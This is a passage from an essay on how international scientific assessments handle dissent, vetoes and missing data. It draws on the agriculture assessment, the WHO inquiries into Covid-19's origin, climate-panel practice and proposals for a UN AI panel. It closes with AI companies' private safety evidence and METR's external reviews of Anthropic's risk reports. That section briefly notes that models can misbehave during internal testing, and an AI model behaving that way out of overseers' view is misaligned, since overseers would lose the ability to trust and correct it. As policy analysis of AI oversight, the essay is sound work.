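The report came out during a sharp rise in world food prices, which helped it make headlines. Watson told reporters that “business as usual is not an option”. Campaigners announced that small-scale farmers and ecological methods were the way forward, but the report was much more equivocal about GM crops, stating that “uncertainty on benefits and harms is unavoidable”.

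Labbouz and Treyer found the report in use at international meetings over the next two years. Experts discussed it in October 2009 at a UN forum on how to feed the world in 2050. In March 2010 Hans Herren, a co-chair, presented it at the first global conference on agricultural research for development. But discussion at meetings where people debate policy does not show that any government changed course.

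The World Bank evaluators looked for that kind of effect in 2010 and judged the assessment's influence so far “modest at best” internationally and “negligible” within countries. A year earlier, Elliott and colleagues had rated the outcome satisfactory and credited the assessment with starting an overdue debate about different ways to develop farming. Their survey asked the assessment's own authors, reviewers and bureau members how useful it had been, so the Bank's evaluators gave the answers limited weight. Both evaluations came early, and ideas can take longer than two years to reach a ministry. But the assessment had closed by then, as its founders had planned, so no permanent body remained to promote or update the findings.

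### Four explanations

The Bank's evaluators blame the subject, writing that farm technology, with its complexity and politics, “proved to be a bridge too far”. They add that the reports gave decision-makers conflicting messages and too little new knowledge. Global Agriculture's *Scientists sound-off on the IAASTD process* similarly reports that the draft had strayed far beyond its brief, into economic, legal and political disputes. One donor official told Scoones, “There is everything and nothing in there.”

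Scoones himself puts more weight on differences over values that nobody had resolved or even discussed openly. The organisers expected evidence and peer review to produce agreement. Campaigners and mainstream scientists both believed that a fair look at the facts would prove them right, but they disagreed about which facts counted. Some wanted statistics, while others wanted farmers' testimony and case studies. The rules allowed authors to record dissent in footnotes and text boxes. Scoones considers this insufficient, because the process had no good way to discuss the assumptions behind a dispute, and some disputes turned into personal attacks.

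Labbouz and Treyer agree that consensus was unrealistic, but suggest that the assessment may have succeeded as advocacy. It gave small farmers and campaign groups a hearing in a debate that others had dominated, and a report they could cite. Labbouz and Treyer may well be right about its value to those groups, but a report that works as advocacy for one side will look partisan to the other. Governments that rely on industrial farming would then expect more false alarms from it and discount its warnings.

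The companies' departure also did practical damage, because an assessment meant to guide farm research lost two of the organisations that did the most of it. Monsanto and Syngenta were each spending about $800 million a year on agricultural research, according to IPBES's *International Assessment of Agricultural Science and Technology for Development*, a catalogue entry by the UN-linked biodiversity panel. The 15 main international public research centres together spent less than $500 million. Scoones thinks the walkout also made it easier for certain governments to pull back and support their industries. The timing fits, but the United States had objected to drafts throughout and might have withheld its approval anyway.

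Many campaigners had a simpler explanation, that the three governments were protecting their GM and farm-export businesses. The American and Canadian notes on trade fit this explanation, as do the American notes on technology and intellectual property. But Brazil, also a major grower of GM crops and exporter of food, approved the summary, as did China and India, which grew smaller amounts of GM crops. Argentina, another major grower, appears on neither list. An economic interest may have made a government more likely to object, but it did not determine whether the government would.

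That 58 governments approved the report helps to separate these explanations. If the companies and the three other governments had been the main obstacle, the report should have had some visible effect in the countries that accepted it. The Bank's evaluators found almost none at national level, which suggests that the report lacked salience because it was too broad and equivocal to help even a willing government choose a policy. Clashing values and interests explain why the companies left better than they explain why the approving governments made little use of the report.

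### What a seat could not buy

By most measures the companies were included. They had as many bureau seats as the campaign groups, their trade body helped pay for the work, and one of their scientists had the chance to write the first draft of the text they cared about most. But being included did not oblige them to stay, and they left. A process can convince dozens of governments that it is fair and still lose the parties whose conduct it most concerns.

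Giving the companies more power would probably have made some campaigners walk out instead. Many had feared from the beginning that the assessment would be a front for promoting GM crops, and a corporate veto over the biotechnology text would have confirmed that fear.

The ozone treaty's technology panel avoided this choice because governments had already decided to restrict CFCs, so a company with a substitute to sell could gain by taking part. The agriculture assessment examined whether the companies' main products should have a large role in future farming, and the companies had much less to gain from an honest answer. A report on whether AI developers can control their most capable models puts them in a similar position.

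Unlike the companies, the three governments stayed until the last session and put their objections in writing, so anyone writing a later assessment would have known which sentences to reconsider. The United States voted against the members of the UN's AI panel before they had written anything, so its vote gave them no such guidance.

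## The search for the origin of Covid-19, where one state held the data

The agriculture assessment could continue after the biotechnology companies left because its authors could find most of their evidence elsewhere. The World Health Organization (WHO) had no such alternative when it investigated the origin of Covid-19. The first known cases were in the Chinese city of Wuhan, so Chinese institutions held the patient records, the samples from local markets and the laboratory files. China could also be blamed for the pandemic, depending on what the investigation found.

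WHO has sponsored two attempts to find the origin of Covid-19, and neither settled it. In 2021 a joint team of Chinese and international scientists ranked four routes by which the virus could have reached people. In 2025 an independent advisory group reported that it could not assess one of those routes because China had not supplied the necessary records.

### Terms that China agreed to

In May 2020 WHO's member states asked it to identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, meaning the animals it came from. WHO sent a small team to China in July to negotiate the details. The resulting terms of reference (WHO, 2020) excluded no hypothesis. But the studies they listed dealt with hospital records, deaths, stored blood, and the animals and goods sold at Wuhan's Huanan market, which many early patients had links to. Laboratory workers were mentioned only as one of several groups whose stored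 blood might be worth testing.

The terms also required China and WHO to agree on the team's members. WHO advertised for experts, considered others whom governments had proposed, and sent China a list of ten. About two weeks later China replied that it had no objection, according to the team's joint report, WHO (2021).

The full team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members. The international members were the ten experts and seven people from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health. Liang Wannian, a Chinese professor, and Peter Ben Embarek, a WHO food safety expert, led the team together. Members served in a personal capacity, and their views were supposed to count equally.

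The work itself was less equal. Chinese researchers began the agreed studies before the international members arrived in January 2021, and the visitors spent two of their four weeks in quarantine, working by video. In one of the largest studies, staff at 233 health institutions in Wuhan reviewed 76,253 patient records from October and November 2019. They picked out 92 possible Covid-19 cases, and later tests and reviews ruled them all out. The international members had not sorted the records themselves, but they could question the methods and ask for more analysis. Their Chinese colleagues often provided it. The later advisory group pointed out that the search criteria were strict enough to miss milder cases.

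### A ranking by consensus

The joint team rated each route on a five-step scale, which it called arbitrary, from “extremely unlikely” to “very likely”. It gave the highest rating to infection through an intermediate animal that had caught the virus from its original host. Direct infection from the original host, possibly a bat, came second, and contaminated frozen food came third. A laboratory accident came last, rated “extremely unlikely”. The team did not state a probability for any of these terms, so they were not calibrated language.

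A reporter at WHO's *Press briefing by the international team studying the origins of the COVID-19* (2021) asked whether the team had published its members' individual estimates. Ben Embarek replied that the Chinese and international members had argued until they reached a consensus. Otherwise, he said, they would have printed the different views, but a report with two or three sets of views “would not have been very helpful”.

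The team's rating of the laboratory route had the weakest support. The team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses, and spoke with staff there and at other laboratories. Ben Embarek acknowledged that the team had audited none of them and had relied on what staff and managers told it. Laboratory staff would probably give reassuring answers whether or not there had been an accident, so such answers should hardly change a sceptic's mind. The team had other arguments, such as the large genetic gap between the pandemic virus and its closest known relatives. Even so, “extremely unlikely” was a strong conclusion to draw from interviews, and the team proposed follow-up research only on the other three routes.

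Ben Embarek defended the ranking as a way to set priorities, which new evidence could change. That is a reasonable use for a rough scale, but governments and journalists were bound to read the ranking as a verdict on the origin.

### Fourteen governments and a director-general

Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United States and eight other countries responded on 30 March 2021, the day the study was published. In a joint statement, published by the UK government as *WHO-convened COVID-19 origins study*, they supported WHO's experts but said the study “was significantly delayed and lacked access to complete, original data and samples”. The statement did not directly accuse China, which it mentioned only as the location of the study.

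Ben Embarek had confirmed part of this complaint. He said the team had trouble getting raw data in some areas, and attributed this to privacy laws, the number of institutions involved and a lack of time. Another team member said China had refused to hand over raw data on early cases, according to *U.S., 13 countries concerned WHO COVID-19 origin study was delayed, lacked access*. The team had presented such gaps as recommendations for future studies. This kept relations with the Chinese side friendly, but it made the missing evidence look like research that had yet to be done.

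The study convened by WHO had all but ruled out a laboratory origin. Health Policy Watch reported that WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, distanced himself from that assessment in a closed briefing for member states before the public had seen it. In a WHO press release, he said that “all hypotheses remain on the table”.

Chinese officials, by contrast, emphasised the agreement. The National Health Commission's *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021) records them telling reporters that the team had reached “key consensuses” on its methods, findings and next steps. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said Liang also briefed diplomats from 29 European countries.

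### Why equal numbers did not produce trust

The two sides had equal numbers and so the same say over the wording, but only one side had access to all the evidence. Five of the 14 protesting governments (Australia, Britain, Denmark, Japan and the United States) had an expert from their own country on the team. Those experts could in principle vouch at home for the discussions they had attended, and several publicly defended the report. But the governments were complaining about data that the team had not seen.

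The need for consensus added to the doubt because it allowed the Chinese members to block any finding. Readers abroad could not tell whether all the members believed "extremely unlikely" or some had accepted the wording to get a joint text. Ben Embarek said that there had been political pressure from all sides but that nobody had made the team remove a critical element. The South China Morning Post reported that he also told the Danish broadcaster TV2 that his Chinese counterparts had resisted including some material. WHO said the interviews dated from March and April and showed no change of position.

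Outsiders also had little to check the Chinese data against, because no instrument abroad had recorded what happened in Wuhan's markets and laboratories in late 2019. When the Soviet Union withheld its map of sulphur emissions, by contrast, other countries could still measure the sulphur that reached them.

Outsiders checked the claims they could. Researchers in Italy and France had reported signs of the virus in samples from before the outbreak in Wuhan, which would have helped anyone arguing that the virus came from outside China. WHO arranged for a laboratory in Rotterdam to retest samples, but the laboratory could not confirm the results. Chinese scientists reported finding no antibodies in 43,850 blood samples from Wuhan donors and no infection in animal samples stored before the outbreak. The advisory group noted that it had not independently verified the animal results.

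### What the second group asked for

WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) in November 2021, after an open call for nominations. Its 27 members, who included scientists from China, Russia and the United States, served in a personal capacity and met 52 times. They advised WHO rather than working in partnership with China. According to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), they had no original raw data from any source and relied mainly on peer-reviewed research.

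The report lists what China had not provided, including:

- more than 500 genetic sequences of the virus from patients early in the pandemic
- details of where the animals sold in Wuhan's markets came from and how officials had tested them
- staff health records, safety records and information about research at Wuhan laboratories

WHO also asked for laboratory audits and interviews with staff. China refused, and proposed investigating laboratories in other countries instead.

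| Possible route | Joint study, 2021 | SAGO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Through an intermediate animal | Likely to very likely | Best supported by the available evidence, together with direct infection |
| Directly from the original host | Possible to likely | Best supported, together with an intermediate animal |
| Frozen food | Possible | No new evidence in favour |
| Laboratory accident | Extremely unlikely | Neither ruled out nor proved, because the information is missing |
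| Deliberate manipulation, then a leak | Not assessed | Not supported by scientific evidence |

Thea Fischer, John Watson, Hung Nguyen-Viet and Elmoubasher Farag served on the 2021 team and also helped write the 2025 report, so new scientists do not fully explain the change on laboratory accidents. The four may have changed their minds, but under the new format the group also no longer needed a Chinese co-chair's agreement to say that it could not judge.

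Records from the farms that supplied the market are also missing, so SAGO's judgement that an animal origin is “best supported” partly reflects which evidence scientists have been able to study. A sceptic could fairly object that SAGO cannot rank a route it says it cannot assess. SAGO partly meets this objection by tying its conclusion to the available data and calling the origin inconclusive.

A government's refusal to share records is hard to interpret because readers can disagree about how likely a government with nothing to hide would be to refuse. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory caused an outbreak, and a 95% chance that the government would withhold the records if it had. If the reader thinks a government with nothing to hide would still withhold them 80% of the time, the refusal should raise the reader's estimate only to 23%. If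 the reader thinks such a government would withhold them 20% of the time, the estimate should rise to 54%. American intelligence agencies suggested in 2021 that China might be holding back for reasons other than guilt. They thought it was unsure where an investigation would lead and resented the political pressure.

### Other governments' secrets

Governments other than China also turned WHO down. SAGO, WHO's advisory group on the origins of pathogens, reviewed seven reports by American agencies and members of Congress. WHO asked for the data behind them but did not get access. Germany told WHO that its own report was still in preparation.

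These requests differ in importance because China held original evidence, while the other governments mainly held intelligence and their own interpretations of it. But listing them all made it harder to accuse SAGO of applying the rule to China alone. SAGO also warned that political bias might have influenced some government reports.

Governments still gave very different accounts of the virus's origin. In April 2025 China published a white paper saying that the search on its territory was finished and that the virus had arrived on frozen products from abroad. SAGO found no new evidence in the paper and disagreed that the search was finished.

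The American government had no single position for SAGO to test. In a 2023 intelligence report, the Energy Department and the FBI favoured a laboratory-associated incident, while the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies favoured natural exposure to an infected animal. The CIA and another agency were undecided. Almost all the agencies agreed that the virus had not been genetically engineered. The media later cited another CIA report, which SAGO could not review because it was not public. In 2024, a House subcommittee wrote that the idea of a laboratory accident was not a conspiracy theory, and Democrats replied that both an accident and an animal origin were plausible.

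### Names missing from the report

SAGO reported its members' disagreements more openly than the joint team had. A footnote names three members who asked not to be listed as authors: Yungui Yang of China, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia and Sowath Ly of Cambodia. A fourth, Carlos Morel, asked the same and resigned two weeks before publication. Maria Guzman of Cuba remained an author, but another footnote records that she disagreed with including the possibility of a laboratory incident.

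Guzman's note states exactly what she objected to, as a dissent note should. The other footnote gives no reasons. Some of the four may have rejected the findings, and others may have feared trouble at home.

Neither the joint study nor SAGO produced a report that scientists from China had signed and China's critics accepted. The joint study had the backing of 17 Chinese members but failed to satisfy 14 governments. The most important gap is that no Chinese scientist signed SAGO's report, although SAGO could be franker about China's refusals.

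### Did listing the gaps help?

The 2025 report held up better in at least one respect. Tedros had publicly departed from the joint team's conclusion in 2021, but his 2025 remarks matched the report. He said all hypotheses “must remain on the table, including zoonotic spillover and lab leak” (Global News, 2025). The 23 listed authors also stood by their work in a later Nature article, *COVID’s origins*.

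This time, critics widely complained that the group had broken no new ground, according to Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025), which puts much of the blame on the data China never provided. The group thus kept more of its credibility, but its report lost salience because governments looking for an answer did not get one. The comparison is not a clean test, because the emergency was over by 2025 and a report that left every main possibility open gave governments less to attack.

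The gaps remained even after they were listed. In March 2021 Peter Daszak, a member of the joint team, said China had agreed to follow its recommendations. Four years later, SAGO still listed systematic sampling of wildlife farms and traders around Wuhan as outstanding.

The most useful new data came from swabs that Chinese scientists took at the Huanan market in January 2020. They released genetic data from the swabs in 2023, while preparing a paper for *Nature*. Foreign researchers then found traces of raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals in stalls where swabs had tested positive for the virus. SAGO, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, called this the most compelling evidence so far of a possible spillover from animals, although it does not prove that the animals were infected. SAGO did not learn of the data until the foreign researchers made their analysis public.

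## Who may change the text, and how disagreement should be shown

Chinese scientists could block any sentence of the 2021 report on the origin of Covid-19, whereas members who disagreed with the 2025 report could only add a footnote or remove their names. Such rules determine who can weaken a warning and whether a distrustful reader can tell that someone has weakened it.

| Assessment | Who sets the questions | Who comments on drafts | Who approves the text | What a dissenter can do |
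|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Government nominees, advisers, companies, civil society | The chair | Ask for a published note (government nominees only) |
| UN AI panel | Its members, within a UN mandate | Its own members | Its members, with no veto | Have the disagreement stated at the end |
| Climate panel | Governments | Experts and governments | Governments, line by line for the summary | Hold out for new wording, or ask for a footnote or an entry in the minutes |
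| Ozone science panel | Governments, through the treaty | Other scientists | Its scientists | Contest the findings in treaty talks |
| Acid-rain programme | Governments, through the convention | National laboratories and modelling centres | Governments, as a basis for talks | Rerun the RAINS model with its own energy forecasts |
| Test-ban monitoring | Governments, through the treaty | Any member state can request more analysis | Nobody, since each state reaches its own verdict | Present its own analysis |
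| Radiation committee | Governments and the committee | National delegations | National delegations of scientists | Argue for other wording at the yearly meeting |
| Agriculture assessment | Governments, with companies and campaigners | Experts and governments | Governments, line by line for the summaries | Add notes to passages or withhold full approval |
| Covid-19 joint study, 2021 | WHO and China | Members from both sides | Both sides, by consensus | Block a sentence |
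| Covid-19 advisory group, 2025 | WHO | Its members | Its members | Add a footnote or remove their name |

Governments set the questions in most of these cases. This usually does the science little harm, because choosing a question does not determine the answer, and it gives officials a reason to read the report. A veto over the text does more damage, because when one objector can block a sentence, readers can infer little from its absence. The acid-rain and test-ban systems avoided this problem by letting doubters redo the analysis, but this only works when both sides have the data.

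The climate panel has another safeguard that does not depend on a veto. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the panel has not formally endorsed, explains that authors must respond to every outside comment on their drafts and give a reason for each one they reject. Two or three review editors per chapter make sure the authors consider the comments. The panel publishes all the comments and responses once governments have accepted the report.

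The International AI Safety Report could copy this without giving any government power over its text. Officials who distrust the chair could then see how he handled their nominee's objections. The briefing calls the task onerous, but an AI report with a few hundred reviewers would receive far fewer comments than the climate panel does.

### A slow report beside a fast one

In 2024, before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single process could produce scientific agreement on AI's risks. Including more countries wins political support but slows the work, and insisting on peer-reviewed research excludes much of the newest evidence, which companies hold. They recommended two reports:

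- a UN report that governments help to write over several years, covering AI's benefits as well as its risks
- a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, in which independent academics control the text and governments do little more than endorse the questions

The UN would formally request the yearly report as a source for its own report, but either could be published before the other. Pouget and colleagues think negotiating the UN report would be useful in itself, because the officials involved would also take part in other talks on AI. They concede that copying the climate panel may be too ambitious, since later bodies built on that model have had less influence.

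An IPCC report can take three to four years. At that pace, if governments had commissioned one on AI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, it would have appeared between late 2025 and late 2026, and they would have agreed its outline before most of the models it had to cover existed. Agreeing on a timetable can also be slow, as the climate panel's dispute over dates shows. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website that supports the two-report plan, calls time the biggest challenge. A slow report would therefore suit subjects that change slowly, such as how to measure harm.

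Having two reports would limit the damage a hostile government could do, because the yearly report would keep coming out even if that government obstructed the UN report for years. But the government could also dismiss the yearly report as the opinion of foreign academics and tell others to wait for the official one.

Governments instead ended up with two fast reports by independent scientists and no slower report negotiated by governments. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the findings on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident was hardly diluted. The United States voted against the panel's members, which seems to support the warning about legitimacy, but it has also left the climate panel, where governments approve every line.

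Pouget and colleagues also rated three candidates for the permanent host that the International AI Safety Report still lacks, and stressed that the ratings were only initial and relative:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
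| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The "strong" rating for the safety institutes no longer seems justified. Pouget and colleagues thought a small group of friendly countries was unlikely to fall out dramatically, but the United States, a leading member, then declined to back the 2026 edition. China did not belong to the network, and could hardly join the OECD's 38 members as an equal. The International Science Council is a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations around the world, so a rival state would have less reason to suspect it of serving another government. But it often raises funds project by project, and a donor that paid for the report could attract the same suspicion as the UN panel's donors.

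### Forty governments and a two-thirds vote

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, looked for a way to involve governments in the UN panel without giving any of them a veto. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, responded to an early draft of the UN resolution with this procedure:

1. The General Assembly elects 40 member states to a council for three years. By custom, the leading AI countries would have seats.
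2. The council approves a committee of 15 to 20 experts who have no direct ties to industry or government.
3. Four working groups publish reports twice a year. The expert committee combines them into an annual report that includes “all credible positions”.
4. Any government on the council can add a footnote of dissent to the annual report, but changing the text takes a two-thirds majority. The council tries to approve the whole report by consensus, and otherwise needs two-thirds.

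A two-thirds majority of 40 is 27 votes, so a lone objector could not delete a finding, which is possible in the climate panel. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties. The procedure would also be quick enough for a yearly report. Readers could see what the council had changed, because the working groups' drafts would already be public.

Large groups of governments would still have a lot of power. Any 14 could block approval of the annual report. The developing countries' bloc has 134 of the UN's 193 members. With the same share of the council, it would hold 28 seats, enough to rewrite the report on its own. Its members might seldom act together, and India has already disagreed with the others about whether the UN panel should make recommendations. But an American administration that expected to lose such votes would have one more reason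 to stay away.

Governments might also leave the footnotes unused. Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that governments on the climate panel rarely use their right to issue minority reports. A government that disliked a finding might prefer to gather votes against it in private. In the end the General Assembly created no such council and left the text to the experts.

### Leaving it to scientists

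Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI researchers should form consensus through NeurIPS, their largest conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best available summary of evidence, but argues that AI scientists have no established process for forming a consensus of their own. The paper proposes piloting a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. These pilots could start with technical questions that hold up policy, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy.

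A yearly conference could keep up with AI, and no government could block its conclusions. But a hostile government could ignore them with few consequences, because governments would have taken no part in reaching them. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, and that visa problems keep some researchers away. A rival state could easily portray the conclusions as the consensus of American industry. That charge would be less convincing on a narrow question that the rival's own laboratories could check.

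Bommasani also accepts that seeking consensus can exclude extreme possibilities from a report, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

### What the 2007 sea-level range left out

In 2007 the climate panel projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range covered the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers and gradual changes in the ice sheets, but not the possibility that ice from Greenland and Antarctica would flow into the sea faster and faster, which existing models could not predict. The summary mentioned this possibility in words. But the top of the range was lower than in the previous report, so anyone who looked only at the numbers would have thought the danger had shrunk.

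The scientists made this choice themselves, so keeping governments away from the text would not have prevented it. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes four options. The scientists could have used the unreliable ice models with a warning attached, shown several rough estimates side by side, or called their range a probable lower bound. Instead they assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant. Several later said in interviews that this was the best judgement possible at the time, and the rough estimates were so new that reviewers had not yet checked them.

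In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the drive for consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then fix on its numbers. They thought that governments already accepted the basic science and now needed to hear about the extremes. In extracts published by Grist, they proposed short reports on single subjects by small groups, “perhaps even by competing teams of experts”. Competing teams might suit rival states, because neither team could tone down the other's findings, and a finding would be more convincing if both teams reached it.

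Solomon, Alley and colleagues (2008), some of whom had worked on the disputed projections, replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* that the article was misleading and pointed to the caveats in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that readers remember the numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications. Commentators were already quoting 59 centimetres as the maximum without any caveat. This is a good argument for putting the caveat in the table, but it does not show that consensus caused the omission, since a cautious scientist working alone with the same poor models might also have left the number out.

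Brysse and colleagues claim more broadly that scientists err "on the side of least drama". They think scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, perhaps more so in groups. For example, the climate panel's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Scientists also have reason to fear overstating a risk. In 1992 NASA scientists warned of a possible ozone hole over the Arctic. A mild late winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the scientists of crying wolf.

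The evidence is suggestive but thin, because it covers few predictions and several of the studies that Brysse and colleagues cite examined the same ones. They also acknowledge that the climate panel's first report overestimated warming. Oppenheimer co-wrote their paper, so it doesn't independently support his earlier argument. Abraham (2013), in *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*, cites a later study and the panel's own revisions as signs that its earlier sea-level projections were too low. But when a newspaper article claimed that climate scientists in general had badly underestimated the problem, a researcher who reviewed it for Science Feedback replied that their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

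Maria Ressa described the UN panel's report as a floor. That description would be more convincing if AI scientists tended to understate risks, as climate scientists have, but it is unknown whether they do. Climate scientists faced years of accusations of alarmism, which may have made them cautious. Some AI researchers work for companies that benefit when people think their products are powerful, which could instead encourage overstatement.

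### Putting numbers to words

For calibrated language, the climate panel uses a scale of fixed likelihood terms, which appears in O’Reilly, in *Uncertainty*:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors use these terms when they can put a probability on a finding, from statistics or a formal survey of experts. Otherwise they state their confidence, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that the panel has not updated this system since 2010, despite complaints that authors apply it inconsistently.

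A fixed scale also gives delegates something to argue about. At the 2021 approval session, Saudi Arabia repeatedly objected to words that were not on the scale, such as "dominant", which O'Reilly interprets as a delaying tactic. Germany wanted stronger wording, and asked why a sentence about land warming faster than the ocean was only "virtually certain" and not a fact. An AI panel that did not need governments' approval would avoid most of these arguments.

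Readers often misunderstand the terms. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed volunteers sentences from the 2007 climate report and asked what probabilities they thought the authors meant. The answers tended to be closer to 50% than the official scale, even among volunteers who had the scale to consult, and they varied with people's views on climate change. A later experiment in 24 countries also found that answers were too close to 50%. Readers understood the terms better when the numbers were printed next to them. Without the numbers, readers of an AI report would probably overestimate the chance of a disaster it called "unlikely" and underestimate the chance of one it called "very likely".

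### Forty experts, two groups

Suppose the 40 members of an AI panel estimate the chance of a severe harm. Thirty put it near 2% and ten put it near 30%. The average is (30 × 2 + 10 × 30) ÷ 40 = 9%, which none of them believes.

The average can also mislead a government. Suppose the harm would cost $100 billion and a safeguard that prevents it costs $5 billion. The safeguard is not worth buying if the probability of harm is 2%, because the expected loss is $2 billion, but it clearly is at 30%, when the expected loss is $30 billion. A government that knows only the average expects to lose $9 billion, so it buys the safeguard.

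A government that knows how the experts are split, and not only their average, can also work out how much to spend on settling the disagreement. If it considers each expert equally likely to be right, there is a 75% chance that the risk is near 2%. Research that revealed which group was right would let it buy the safeguard only if necessary. Its expected cost would fall from $5 billion to $2.75 billion (three-quarters of $2 billion plus a quarter of $5 billion), so it should be willing to spend up to $2.25 billion on that research.

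| What the panel publishes | What a government learns | How a rival could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| A consensus sentence: “Severe harm is unlikely” | Every member puts the risk below a third | Quote “unlikely” as a reason to do nothing, or claim that others weakened a warning |
| A range: 2% to 30% | Members disagree widely, but not how many hold each view | Quote whichever end suits it |
| A finding of about 2%, with a dissent note from ten members | How many disagree, and why if the note explains it | Present the note as proof that nothing is settled, or press its own nationals not to sign |
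| The full distribution: 30 near 2%, ten near 30% | How many members hold each view | Get people with predictable opinions onto the panel |

The consensus sentence is the easiest to agree on and the least informative. All 40 members could sign it, because "unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33% on the climate panel's scale. If they described the 9% average instead, they would have to write "very unlikely", which the ten worried members think is false.

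Publishing the distribution gives governments the most information, but it also makes it more tempting to influence who sits on the panel. Replacing five of the 30 calmer members with five worried ones would raise the average from 9% to 12.5%. One worried member who answered 100% instead of 30% would raise the average by almost two percentage points. The median would stay at 2% in both cases, but it would also stay there if all ten worried members were certain of disaster. The panel would do better to publish every estimate, with the main reasons for the high and low ones.

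Showing disagreement is politically risky because, as Hulme points out, people who expect good science to be unanimous can use a single dissenter to discredit a whole report. Other scholars answer that visible minority views add to a report's authority, because they show that the process was fair. The second argument is stronger when the readers are rival states, since they already suspect that somebody has suppressed a view. But dissenters have to specify what they reject, as Maria Guzman did in the 2025 Covid report.

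Separating scientific disagreement from policy disagreement also helps. The IPCC (1998) adopted principles, since amended, that place differing scientific views in the report itself and differences over policy or procedure in the record of the meeting. An AI panel with the same rule could record a government's complaint about sovereignty without making it look like an expert's doubt about the evidence.

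Naming the experts behind each estimate would show whether the split followed national lines, as it did among the seismologists in 1959. A Chinese official would probably take the 30% estimate more seriously if Chinese members shared it. But naming those members would expose them to pressure at home. No country can have more than two people on the UN panel, so even a breakdown by nationality would nearly identify them. A secret ballot with published totals would protect them, and they could still assure their own governments in private that the count was honest.

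## What AI companies know and what an assessment can use

A panel that publishes every member's estimate of a risk can still mislead governments if its members have not seen the best evidence. AI companies hold much of that evidence and publish only part of it, so an assessment based only on published work often describes models that the companies have already surpassed. Private data can make an assessment more current, but outsiders cannot check claims based on that data, and a rival state has little reason to trust them.

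### What companies keep to themselves

Private data would help an assessment most on four subjects:

- the abilities of models that a company has not released
- incidents in which a model misbehaved during training, testing or use inside the company
- how people use and misuse released models
- how much AI is speeding up the company's own research

Companies publish long documents about their models, but these can be vague on basic points. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a zero for explaining how it acquires training data, although the company had listed broad categories such as public internet pages and material from partners.

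METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, has seen more of AI companies' internal information than most outsiders. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey. The public saw only a summary of the results. In May, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

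A public summary can also be more reassuring than the private text. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that “it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall”. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

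The public wording was defensible, but an assessment that quoted it would have missed how close the company thought it was to its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

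### Who gets in and who can redact

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff much the same access to its systems as its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can redact them.

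METR had been working inside Anthropic since August to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks there and held about 15 interviews. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

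Some evidence on the pace of AI progress is public. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR published the numbers, so a sceptical reader can choose between these explanations or propose another.

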